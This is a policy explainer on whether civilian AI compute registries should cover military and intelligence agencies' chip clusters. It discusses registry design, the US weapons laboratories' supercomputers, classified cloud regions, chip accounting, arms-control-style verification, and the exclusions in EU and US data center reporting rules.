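# Civilian registry jurisdiction over military and intelligence agency AI compute

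## What is a compute registry, and what AI compute do defense and intelligence agencies use?

A compute registry is an official record of who holds large stocks of AI chips, where the chips are and how much computing each group of them can do. The idea appeals to people who want governments to monitor advanced AI, because training the most capable systems takes thousands of specialized chips, which are easier to find and count than software or expertise. Companies own most of these chips, but the US military, intelligence agencies and nuclear weapons laboratories also use large numbers of them, some in their own buildings and some in buildings that companies run for them. A civilian registry, kept by a body outside the defense and intelligence agencies, would be incomplete unless it covered those chips too.

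### What an entry would record

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. It is usually counted in AI chips, which are high-end data center processors such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. A cluster is a set of AI chips on one network that can work together on one task. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of compute that can be viewed as a single system, even when its parts are far apart, though the overhead of communicating over distance usually keeps them in one place. Counting clusters is therefore different from counting data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that there are tens of thousands of data centers worldwide, with AI chips likely in only a small fraction of them, and recommends tracking the chips.

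What would an entry hold? A good model is the dataset that Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, assembled from public sources. For each machine they looked for the number and type of chips, the owner, the location, the performance and the date it started work, and they estimated its power needs. A registry entry could follow that list closely:

- the holder, who owns the chips
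- the operator, who runs them from day to day
- the location
- the type and number of chips
- the power capacity of the site
- the purpose

The holder and operator often differ in government, where an agency may own a machine that a contractor runs. Power capacity gives a rough check on the chip count. xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other overhead. A declared stock of only 20,000 such chips at a 300-megawatt site would need explaining, because they would use only about 30 megawatts.

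A chip's purpose is harder to record than its owner or location. Most AI development takes place on rented chips, as Sastry and colleagues point out, so a regulator who knows the owner and address may still not know who is using the machine or for what. They treat the reporting of use as a separate measure from the registry. Purpose is presumably also the field an intelligence agency would most want to leave blank.

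Proposals for a registry come in two designs, which differ in who reports. In a cluster register, the holder of the chips declares what it has. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a low-tech version in which countries report the data centers that house AI chips, count the chips in each and keep the list current. Inspectors then visit to confirm that a random sample of the listed chips is there. In a chip ledger, makers, sellers and resellers report each transfer, ideally with a unique identifier on every chip, so that each chip can be traced from the factory to its last user.

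The difference matters for secret facilities because an agency can decline to declare a cluster, but it almost certainly bought the chips from someone else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that even classified state projects will probably have acquired their chips through traceable channels. A ledger might therefore show 10,000 chips going to a defense contractor while the register lists no matching cluster.

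### Where the idea comes from, and whether anyone has done it

The usual reference is a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues. They argue that compute is better suited to regulation than data or algorithms because large clusters are detectable, owners can deny others access to them, the amount of compute is measurable, and a handful of companies control the supply of chips. They describe an "international AI chip registry" of the ledger type as one possible measure, without fully endorsing it. The proposal is slightly older. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) traces mandatory reporting of chip possession, transfer and decommissioning to a 2023 paper by Fist and Grunewald on export controls.

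The United States came close to creating a register of computing clusters in 2023. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed that October, required those who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule along these lines in 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

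No country appears to have had a working compute registry at the end of 2026, though the evidence is indirect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reported no known central tracking of AI chips in June 2025, and work from 2026 still treats the registry as something to build. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates a registry feasible in the near term, one step behind trade data analysis, which it considers deployable now. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges states to identify the stockpiles of AI chips within their own borders and abroad, which suggests they had not yet done so. A government could still be keeping a partial list without disclosing it.

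Several related schemes exist or are planned. Malaysia plans to use data centers' power consumption to catch chip smugglers, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. In the US Congress, the Chip Security Act would require mechanisms to show whether exported chips have been diverted. It deals with chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would not cover a US agency's domestic clusters.

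### Four powers

Jurisdiction over a cluster means legal authority over it. The word covers four separate powers, and a regulator may hold one without the others.

- The power to be told obliges the holder to report. A bill from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer would make AI data centers above 50 megawatts report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).
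- The power to check lets officials compare the report with the facts. The committee text of the Chip Security Act offers periodic on-site audits or inventories as one option, which Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes because an inspection that the host can predict gives it time to move chips off the site.
- The power to order lets a regulator make the holder change something or stop. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a power company to shut down a reactor.
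- The power to punish attaches a penalty to disobedience. New York's RAISE Act, a law on large AI developers, sets fines of up to $1 million for a violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

Secrecy affects these powers unevenly. An agency can give a classified report to a cleared official without letting anyone into its facilities. A check requires a person inside the building or a substitute that both sides trust. An order may interfere with a military operation, and a fine that one federal agency pays to another mostly moves money within the treasury. Whether a civilian registry could cover military compute may well have a different answer for each of the four powers.

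### The weapons laboratories

The best-documented government computers belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Its three weapons laboratories are Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia.

Livermore's El Capitan is the largest publicly measured defense or intelligence machine. It contains about 44,500 AMD MI300A chips, each combining a conventional processor with the kind of accelerator that AI work needs. It is mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons, which the United States no longer tests by explosion. A registry that counts chips would still include it, because the hardware can also run AI. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) lists a neural network code alongside the physics codes in the machine's acceptance tests.

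Los Alamos National Laboratory's Venado supercomputer, built in 2024 with 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, was used for open science in its first year. It moved to a classified network in 2025 and by August of that year was running OpenAI's reasoning models for all three NNSA laboratories, according to NNSA (2025). Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia are building the laboratory's next machine for weapons work, Mission, to replace an older system called Crossroads. Mission will have one section for training AI models with more than 500 billion parameters and another for running frontier models. Los Alamos's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026) schedules the first hardware to arrive in November 2026, the rest by September 2027, and classified production to start in March 2028. The document lists the types of chips but not the total number.

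Whether a registry would include machines of this size depends on the threshold set by law. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, a scale that easily includes Venado. Pilz and colleagues used a moving threshold, counting a system if it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system when it started up. In March 2025 that meant about 2,000 chips of the type in Colossus, and Venado's are of the same generation. But the performance of leading machines was doubling every nine months. If that pace held, 1% of the leader's performance would equal roughly 10,000 of those chips by the end of 2026. A registry with a moving threshold would by then have dropped Venado and kept El Capitan. Commercial clusters have grown so fast that a threshold designed for them could exclude much of the government's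 own hardware, even without a national security exemption.

### Agency data centers and classified clouds

Agencies also own data centers that do more general work. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, for instance, is the primary data center for the Enterprise Secure Network Hub, a central classified computing environment for the sites that design and make nuclear weapons. The lab says the hub is meant to speed up design work across those sites, but it gives no chip count or power figure (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). An agency can therefore acknowledge a facility without disclosing most of what a registry entry would require.

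The largest figures are for the third category, cloud regions that companies build and run for classified work. A region is a group of data centers that a cloud company offers as one service. Amazon opened its first Top Secret region, physically cut off from the public internet, in 2014 and its first Secret region in 2017, and has since added a second of each. It has now announced up to $50 billion of further investment to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity across its Top Secret regions, its Secret regions, and GovCloud, its unclassified service for government. Construction is due to begin in 2026. The announcement does not divide the total among the three or state how much capacity is already running, so the classified share could be large or small.

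Even so, 1.3 gigawatts is about 44 times what El Capitan draws. At the Colossus rate of 1.5 kilowatts a chip, it would power about 870,000 chips, though the true number would probably be lower because newer chips each use more electricity.

Other companies are entering the same business. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the defense contractor Leidos plan to run an AI cloud for US intelligence and defense inside data centers with accreditation for secret material, as Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reported. Even the weapons complex, which has its own supercomputers, is buying in: NNSA (2026) has set up a cloud with Amazon for secret nuclear weapons data. Amazon has also opened a Secret cloud for private industry's classified work and offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits, according to Konkel (2026), in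 *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*. (The private data centers that the Pentagon wants to attract to nine military sites, which ServerNews' *ЦОД с боеприпасами* (2026) reports, are a different matter, since the land is military but the customers need not be.)

This shift makes a machine's owner a poor guide to who uses it. Pilz and colleagues found that the public sector's share of AI supercomputer performance had fallen below 20% by 2025, while companies' share had risen from 40% to 80% in six years. However, they sorted machines by owner, so a classified cloud region that Amazon owns would count toward the companies' share. Their data came from public reports and covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, so an unannounced cluster would not have been counted at all. Such figures can't provide a reliable total for military and intelligence compute.

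### A public machine with secret work

The supercomputer El Capitan moved from the open network to Livermore's classified one in March 2025. Its calculations are secret, but the Top500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, publishes its specifications. The June 2026 entry in TOP500 (2026) ranks it second and gives its owner, laboratory, chip type, 11,340,000 processor cores, speed of 1.809 exaflops (billion billion calculations a second) and power draw of 29,685 kilowatts. It was still second in November, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

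A system's existence and size can therefore be public while its use stays classified, and in this case the agency disclosed both voluntarily. The documents above provide less information about other systems. The following shows how much of a registry entry could be filled in from those documents.

| Field | El Capitan | Mission | Amazon's classified regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Energy Department (NNSA) | Energy Department (NNSA) | Amazon |
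| Operator | Lawrence Livermore | Los Alamos | Amazon |
| Location | Livermore, California | Los Alamos, New Mexico | Region names only |
| Chips | AMD MI300A, about 44,500 | Nvidia Vera and Rubin, no total | Amazon and Nvidia chips, no total |
| Power | 29.7 megawatts | Not stated | Part of a planned 1.3 gigawatts |
| Purpose | Weapons simulation | Weapons simulation, AI training and use | Defense and intelligence work, in general terms |

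The Top500 list cannot substitute for a registry because entry is voluntary and it ranks machines on a test of conventional scientific arithmetic. The system in first place, China's LineShine, has no AI accelerators. In late 2025 the clusters in China's national laboratories and the supercomputing center at the University of Illinois were staying off the list, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025). LineShine first appeared in June 2026, which shows that even a machine large enough to rank first can remain unlisted until its owners choose to enter it.

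## What are the arguments for and against including their clusters?

The main argument for including these clusters is that, without them, a registry's records can't distinguish chips the army holds in secret from chips a smuggler has stolen, because both are missing. The main argument against is that an enemy could exploit the list. These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because accounting for missing chips requires only a national total for the army's chips, while an enemy would want the address and size of each cluster.

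### A worked balance

The basic check on a registry is that the number of chips recorded as held should equal the number acquired minus those retired or exported. The figures below are invented and describe a country that has acquired 10.0 million AI chips, retired 0.5 million and exported none.

| Millions of chips (invented figures) | Military says nothing | Military declares a total |
|---|---|---|
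| Acquired | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Retired | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Should still be in the country | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Recorded in the civilian registry | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Declared by defense and intelligence agencies | none | 0.6 |
| Unexplained | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If the military says nothing, 0.7 million chips are unexplained. They may be military stock, errors in the records, or chips diverted to unauthorized buyers. The registry's staff can't tell which, and they can't safely assume that the whole gap is military, because smuggling on this scale is plausible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

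If the defense and intelligence agencies declared a total of 0.6 million chips, with no addresses or breakdown by agency, the unexplained part would fall from 0.7 million to 0.1 million. Baker and colleagues put frontier AI development near the scale of hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, when xAI's Colossus had 200,000. A gap of 0.7 million could hide three clusters the size of Colossus, while a gap of 0.1 million could hide only half of one. Leading clusters have grown since, and at the pace that Pilz and colleagues measured, 100,000 chips of that generation would amount to about a tenth of the largest machine at the end of 2026. An honest declaration would therefore largely rule out a secret project at the frontier.

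A registry that left out military and intelligence clusters would not be enough to enforce a strict limit on training. The MIRI draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations (a trillion trillion), about a third of what was used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model. By the draft's estimates, 100,000 H100 chips could perform that many operations in under three hours.

The last 0.1 million is also unreliable, because it equals 1% of acquisitions and a 1% mistake in the sales records could create or conceal it. The figure for retired chips may be even less reliable, since owners have little reason to document what happens to dead hardware. The MIRI draft deals with this by counting broken and surplus chips as working until officials certify their destruction.

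Classified clouds add a risk of double counting. Suppose the agencies declare 0.1 million chips that are in a cloud company's data centers and that the company has already registered. The registry and the agencies together then account for only 9.3 million different chips, and the true gap is 0.2 million.

The agencies could also declare too many chips. If they declared 0.7 million while holding 0.6 million, the balance would be zero even though 100,000 chips were missing. A domestic regulator looking for smugglers may be willing to trust its own army's figure, but a foreign government would not, because it is worried about that army.

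Real records are less complete than the invented ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. But tracing a chip to its owner doesn't show where it is, and Epoch had identified the facilities for only 15% of the chips. It also doesn't show who uses the chip, so the chips in Amazon's classified regions would presumably count as traced.

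A defender of secrecy could accept all of this and still object that a civilian office need not do the sum. The registry could send its figure of 8.8 million to a cleared official in the defense ministry, who would add the military figure and look for a gap. That would work if the only aim were to tell the government whether chips had gone missing. But the ministry would then be checking its own declaration, and everyone else would have to trust the result.

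### Relabeling, state projects and treaty partners

If a law excludes military clusters as a class, anyone who wants to avoid the registry has a reason to get their cluster designated as military, perhaps by leasing land on a base. A government could also remove every large cluster in the country from the registry by designating all AI data centers as military facilities. The MIRI draft notes that other agreements might prefer this designation, given the threat the data centers could pose.

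Limiting the exclusion to small sites would not solve the problem, because small sites can work together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a training run that needs 100,000 H100s, spread over 20 data centers with 5,000 each. Even if this cost 30% more than using a single site, a state could afford it. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, and according to the paper, a state could probably hide a cluster of that size. It also notes that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, with electrical outputs from tens to low hundreds of megawatts, so a military may have power supplies that no civilian utility can see.

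Few companies would take on classified work merely to avoid filling in a form once a year, because such work requires cleared staff and accredited buildings and restricts whom they can serve. I expect the incentive to stay weak as long as registration brings no further duties, and to grow if registered clusters also face inspections or limits on training. A government can hide a project more easily, because it decides for itself what to classify.

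A more basic reason for inclusion is that governments may run dangerous projects themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that major AI projects will involve states, and that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading an agreement. According to the MIRI draft, written in late 2025, large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but governments might build them as they came to see what was at stake. A registry that covered only private clusters would miss any that were built.

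A registry record could let people outside the chain of command, such as legislators with clearances, learn that a very large cluster exists before the project is finished. But a civilian registrar can't stop a head of government who is determined to build something, and a chip count doesn't show what a cluster is for. The value of the record depends on who may read it and what they can do with the information.

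Treaty partners have the strongest reason to want these clusters included. In any agreement between the United States and China to limit AI training, each side would worry most about the chips that were hardest for it to observe. The MIRI draft predicts that each country will assume the other is hiding chips. It also says that intelligence agencies may be unable to find out what a rival is doing in projects inside military facilities. An agreement that excluded those facilities would restrict each country's companies but not its military, and it is hard to see why either side would sign it.

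Even if a partner would never trust a domestic registry and would rely on its own satellites, spies and inspectors, those inspectors would need a declared figure for military chips to check against. Without one, a partner that found an unlisted cluster on a base could not call it a violation, because nobody had claimed that the cluster did not exist.

### The case for leaving them out

The most obvious objection is that a registry would give enemies a list of targets. The MIRI draft supports this worry. Its register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips in every cluster, with serial numbers where available, and the body keeping it would pass everything it learned to both the United States and China. A separate article authorizes cyberattacks, seizures and military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort against anyone trying to build superintelligence. The notes to the draft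 list it as an advantage that chips in a few known places are easier to disable.

Large sites, however, are hard to hide with or without a registry. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier for satellite images that found every data center above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) in its test sample. Rivals have also exchanged the locations of military sites. START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, included a classified agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union shared the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic arms.

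This reply works well for a large, isolated building on a known base but badly for small clusters, since the same classifier missed all four sites below 10 megawatts. It also fails for a classified cloud region in an ordinary-looking data center, because a satellite image doesn't show who the customer is. If a registry listing the addresses of those sites leaked, an enemy would learn something new, so the case for excluding them seems stronger to me.

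A cluster's size can reveal a program even when the address stays secret. Anyone who knows how many chips an agency has can estimate how large a model it could train. By the estimates in the MIRI draft, 1,000 H100s need about 12 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, and 10,000 need a little over one day. If an agency's entry rose from 1,000 chips to 10,000, a rival would learn that something new had started and roughly when.

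The usual remedy for this kind of leak is to report less detail. In the invented country, an extra 9,000 chips would raise the military total of 600,000 by only 1.5%, which an outsider could easily mistake for routine purchases. The agencies could also declare a range, but that makes the balance less precise. If they declared between 500,000 and 700,000 chips, the unexplained part could be anywhere from zero to 200,000, which is enough for a cluster the size of Colossus.

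A third objection is that the database itself would be a security risk. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information and centralize information and power. They also note that states have historically insisted on verification methods that do not leak secrets. A civilian agency may be a poor place to keep such a database. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, a civilian agency, disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. A registry that listed every military cluster alongside every commercial one would be an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service.

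The agencies could meet much of this objection by keeping their own file on a classified network and sending the civilian registry only a total. Nuclear safeguards rules treat some military material this way. The information is also less well protected today than the objection implies, because chip makers, server vendors and distributors already have sales records that a spy could start from. Still, those records are scattered and incomplete, and a government file that corrected their errors would be more useful to a spy.

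Military officers would probably object for a different reason. A commander is responsible for whether a system works and for the people who depend on it. If a civilian official could order the system to stop, the commander would still be responsible for it without controlling it, and the official might lack the clearance to know what the system was doing. This is a serious argument against letting a registry give orders, but a weak one against requiring reports, because a commander who reports a number of chips gives up no control over them. The argument also assumes that the commander's own people bear the risk. An accident with a powerful AI system could harm people far outside the chain of command, and a commander has neither the authority nor the information to decide on their behalf.

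Including these clusters could also hinder military operations. The MIRI draft would require 14 days' notice and approval before anyone moved AI chips, even within a country. A unit in a war could not wait two weeks to replace damaged hardware. The draft allows emergency transfers for safety or security reasons, with notice as soon as practicable, but an army at war might claim that exception for every transfer. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights, which would probably be impossible for a cluster on a warship.

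This kind of delay comes from having to ask permission. The same draft requires each country to update its register every 90 days, and a quarterly count after the fact would not hold up an operation. But the burden depends on the threshold. The draft covers any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (a measure of computing capacity in units of one Nvidia H100 chip), which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed it. At that level, a large military might have to track many small systems, including some that have nothing to do with AI. A threshold in the thousands of chips would leave only a short list of large installations.

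### What proposed agreements say about military chips

The MIRI draft would require each country to declare every cluster above the threshold within its jurisdiction, with no exclusion for armed forces or intelligence agencies. At sites that are sensitive for national security, however, inspectors could rely more on automated methods, foreign inspectors could have less physical access, and visits could follow stricter security rules. According to the draft's notes, this flexibility is a compromise, because militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centers, but someone must still verify that no prohibited work is happening there. Different rules for different sites could also damage the agreement if countries thought them unfair, according to the notes.

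The draft is weaker on military clusters that a country fails to declare. Another country could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the order. But the order needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own bases. A veto would look suspicious, which may deter its use, but it would leave other countries unsure whether the site held an undeclared cluster. The draft also protects whistleblowers, including by offering asylum abroad. Baker and colleagues think the effectiveness of whistleblower programs depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A military program can select its staff for loyalty.

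Inspectors at a military site would need to search for undeclared chips as well as count the declared ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors catalog the identifiers on chips and match them to the declared inventory. This would confirm the declared chips but miss any that a host had put in secret rooms or in areas that supposedly contain none, a problem that *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out. The countermeasures it describes include equipment that detects chips and inspectors who watch the exits of rooms and buildings. A military host might accept the inventory check but refuse a search for hidden chips.

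*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends against placing AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, because inspections there are more likely to leak secrets. It also recommends keeping AI chips apart from other computers, so that other heavy workloads don't confuse inspectors' measurements of a building's power use. The US nuclear weapons laboratories, with machines such as El Capitan, already depart from both recommendations. One of the paper's main checks is to rerun a sample of declared workloads on a trusted machine, which at these laboratories would mean showing weapons codes to whoever reran them.

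The same paper covers military chips where they do exist, and it estimates that a government could set up its registry in less than a year. It concedes that monitoring military data centers could create security risks and that methods range from security cameras, which are the least intrusive, to rerunning workloads, which is the most. It argues that the danger from the AI activity itself would probably outweigh these drawbacks in most cases. Someone who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe would weigh them differently, and differing views on that question probably explain much of the disagreement over military compute.

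Baker and colleagues cover military chips by implication. The party proving its compliance can be a government, and one of their goals, with no exception for armed forces, is to verify that no actor has hidden AI data centers or large scattered collections of chips. They also list limits on military AI among the rules that states might want to verify. One example is a restriction on frontier models specialized for military purposes, which inspectors could check by looking for weapons data in the training material. They caution that a narrow military task may often need only a small model, which their methods, designed for large projects, might miss. Much of what they propose aims to let a verifier confirm a claim without seeing the models, data or code behind it. If the technology matured, it would answer some of the secrecy objections, but they say many of the devices do not exist yet or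 still need testing.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not address whether a registry should include military and intelligence clusters. They compare eight proposals for international agreements, seven of which include a registry of chip locations, and ask how small a cluster can get before the methods for finding it fail. They conclude that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, but that no method can fully rule out an actively concealed site, even one with 100,000. Their starting principle is that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control, which would logically include military capacity. But they set aside legal and sovereignty obstacles and assess only technical feasibility, so they do not discuss how to persuade a defense ministry to declare its chips.

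## Which existing and proposed data center registers leave military sites out?

Most proposals for AI treaties would count military chips, but the data center registers that governments have adopted or drafted usually leave military sites out. These registers mainly record electricity and water use, and none counts AI chips, so they are an imperfect model for a compute registry. But their drafters still had to decide how to define a military site in law and who determines whether a building qualifies.

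### The European database

The closest working example is the European Union's database on data centers. Article 12 of *Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2023), usually called the Energy Efficiency Directive, created it, and operators had to submit their first reports by September 15, 2024. Operators must report every year on any data center whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. That is enough power for 300 to 400 AI chips of the kind in xAI's Colossus, so the threshold covers almost any cluster that a compute registry would need to track.

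*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out what data center operators must report. They must give each data center's name, owner, operator, municipality, type and opening month, along with figures for power demand, floor area, energy, water, waste heat and data traffic. *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the industry's trade association, EUDCA, counts 31 items in all. The number of AI chips is not among them, so a regulator would have to estimate it from the power figure.

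The database shows the public only totals for each country and the whole EU. Reports on individual sites go to the Commission and the country where the site is located, and both must keep them confidential. The EUDCA guide notes that this conflicts with the directive itself, which requires member states to make operators publish each site's name, owner and municipality. In Austria, Leonore Gewessler (2024), then the minister responsible for energy, told the upper house of parliament that operators would publish their location and installed capacity on their websites and report them to E-Control, the energy regulator.

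Military sites are missing from both the published and the confidential records. Article 12(2) leaves out data centers "used for, or providing their services exclusively with the final aim of," either defense or civil protection. (The text joins the two with "and", but requiring both would exempt few sites.) How much this leaves out depends on whether "exclusively" also applies to "used for". If it doesn't, a commercial data center could be exempt even if a defense ministry rents only a tenth of it.

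The EU's courts generally interpret exceptions narrowly, so they would probably resist excusing the building's owner from all reporting because of the ministry's tenth. The literal wording does support that result, because "exclusively" limits only the second half of the phrase, and the building is "used for" defense. But this reading makes the second half redundant, since a data center that serves only defense is also used for defense. Lawyers usually take such redundancy as a sign that they have misread the first half. The literal reading would also let a company stay out of the database by signing one small defense contract.

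Applying "exclusively" to both halves closes the loophole, so the owner would have to report the building. Oddly, though, an army would also have to report its own data center if the center also hosted a military museum's website.

The most sensible reading is probably that the two halves describe different operators. "Used for" would cover sites that armed forces or civil protection agencies run for themselves, even if they do some civilian work there. "Exclusively" would apply to companies that sell services to those bodies, so a company's site would be exempt only if all its work was for defense or civil protection. The owner of the rented building would have to report it.

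No member state appears to have settled publicly how to treat mixed sites. Gewessler said that data centers for national defense, civil protection and disaster protection were naturally exempt and that all others would report, but this doesn't cover a site that does both kinds of work. Germany has its own register, with a threshold of 300 kilowatts. A draft law would raise that to the European figure of 500, according to the comparison of texts in Table.Media's *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026). *Handlungsbedarf bei Anforderungen aus dem Energieeffizienzgesetz für Rechenzentren der kritischen Infrastruktur*, a lobbying paper on the data centers of German grid operators, asks for an exception similar to the one for military infrastructure. The industry evidently believes that German law has a military exception, but the request doesn't specify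 its scope.

Article 12(2) doesn't mention intelligence. A civilian intelligence service's data center arguably serves neither defense nor civil protection. In practice, its government would probably file nothing, on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

For a registry, the worst feature of the European exclusion may be that the database doesn't show where it has been used. Article 12 doesn't require operators to claim the exclusion or governments to count the sites that use it, so the database looks the same whether a country has no military data centers or fifty. The exclusion mainly keeps information about these sites from the Commission, since the public wouldn't see individual entries anyway, except where a country makes operators publish them.

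### Excluding a purpose or an owner

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a clearer exclusion, based entirely on purpose. Under Article 2(3), the law doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of organization is involved. The exclusion covers a company's targeting software but not an army's system for screening civilian job applicants. According to recital 24, an explanatory note at the start of the Act, a military system comes under the law if someone uses it for a civilian purpose, even temporarily. The Act doesn't create a register of compute. Its closest equivalent is a requirement that developers notify the Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

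The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention has no register either, but unlike the AI Act, it treats national defense and national security differently. It excludes national defense, so it does not cover an army's AI. A country also need not apply it to activities that protect national security, such as an intelligence agency's use of AI, but those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions.

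Exclusions can also depend on who owns or runs a data center. NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity directive (European Union, 2022), doesn't apply to public bodies that work in national security, public security, defense or law enforcement. Recital 8, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, limits this exclusion to bodies that work predominantly, though not necessarily exclusively, in those areas. Companies that work only for those bodies are not automatically excluded, but a member state may exempt specific ones from some of the directive's obligations. Unlike an exclusion, an exemption requires an official to decide to release a particular company, so the government at least knows which companies it has exempted.

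Ownership is a useful test for a compute registry because it rarely changes and officials can usually establish it from land records and contracts. But a register that excluded everything the military owns would omit an army's payroll servers and still include a Top Secret cloud region that belongs to Amazon. Excluding sites by purpose would sort both correctly, but a cluster's purpose can change in an afternoon, when the operator loads a different model. The registrar could check the stated purpose only by looking at the work, so in most secret facilities it would have to take the holder's word.

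### The American cluster rule of 2024

Unlike the European database, the American reporting scheme under Executive Order 14110 covered AI clusters themselves. In September 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed a rule to put the scheme into effect. The rule would have applied to any "covered U.S. person" who acquired, developed or came to possess a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. That person would have had to report to the department every quarter, including on plans for the next six months, and answer its follow-up questions within 30 days.

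The rule's covered U.S. persons were citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any entity "organized under the laws of the United States" or of a jurisdiction within it. The last category could be stretched to include federal agencies, since Congress creates most of them by law, and the rule had no exclusion for the military. But American courts presume that "person" in a law doesn't mean the federal government, and the Supreme Court applied this presumption to the Postal Service in a 2019 patent case, *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service*.

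The rule's background also suggests that Commerce did not have agencies in mind. The rule would have joined a set of regulations on industry surveys. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that wrote it, presented it in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) as a requirement for leading AI developers and cloud providers. The bureau expected at most 15 companies to report, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. It wanted to learn what industry could do for national defense, so it had little reason to ask the Pentagon about the Pentagon's own computers.

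The rule didn't exclude classified work, so on its face it would have covered a cloud contractor's classified clusters. It might also have covered the contractors that run the nuclear weapons laboratories, since they arguably possess the machines there.

The threshold would have excluded the laboratories. Each of El Capitan's 44,500 chips can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. Together they reach about 4.4 × 10¹⁹, less than half the threshold. Even 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed, would leave the machine slightly below it. The 1.3 gigawatts that Amazon plans to add for government customers could exceed the threshold several times over, depending on how the company divides the chips into clusters.

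Commerce never finalized the rule, and the executive order behind it is no longer in force. But the rule also relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president collect information from industry for national defense. Commerce could not have published what companies told it unless the president found that withholding the information was contrary to the national defense. As long as Congress keeps the act in force, a later president could try again without a new law, but the result would probably be another survey of industry.

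### The bills of 2026

Members of Congress have since proposed several data center registers, more out of worry about electricity and water than about AI itself. Senator Mark Warner's S.5054, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, deals with government sites in the most detail. Under the bill, data centers with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, 50 times the European threshold, would report their use of water, electricity and backup power every year. The Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency would publish the reports.

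The bill excludes "dedicated" federal data centers, defined as those "owned and operated exclusively by or for the Federal Government". The definition expressly includes the intelligence agencies. The words "or for" presumably extend the exclusion to a building that Amazon owns and runs only for intelligence agencies. Even one outside customer makes the building a "dual-use" data center. Amazon's Secret cloud for private industry might well count as dual-use if it shares a building with an agency's cloud, because a defense contractor is not part of the government even when its work is secret.

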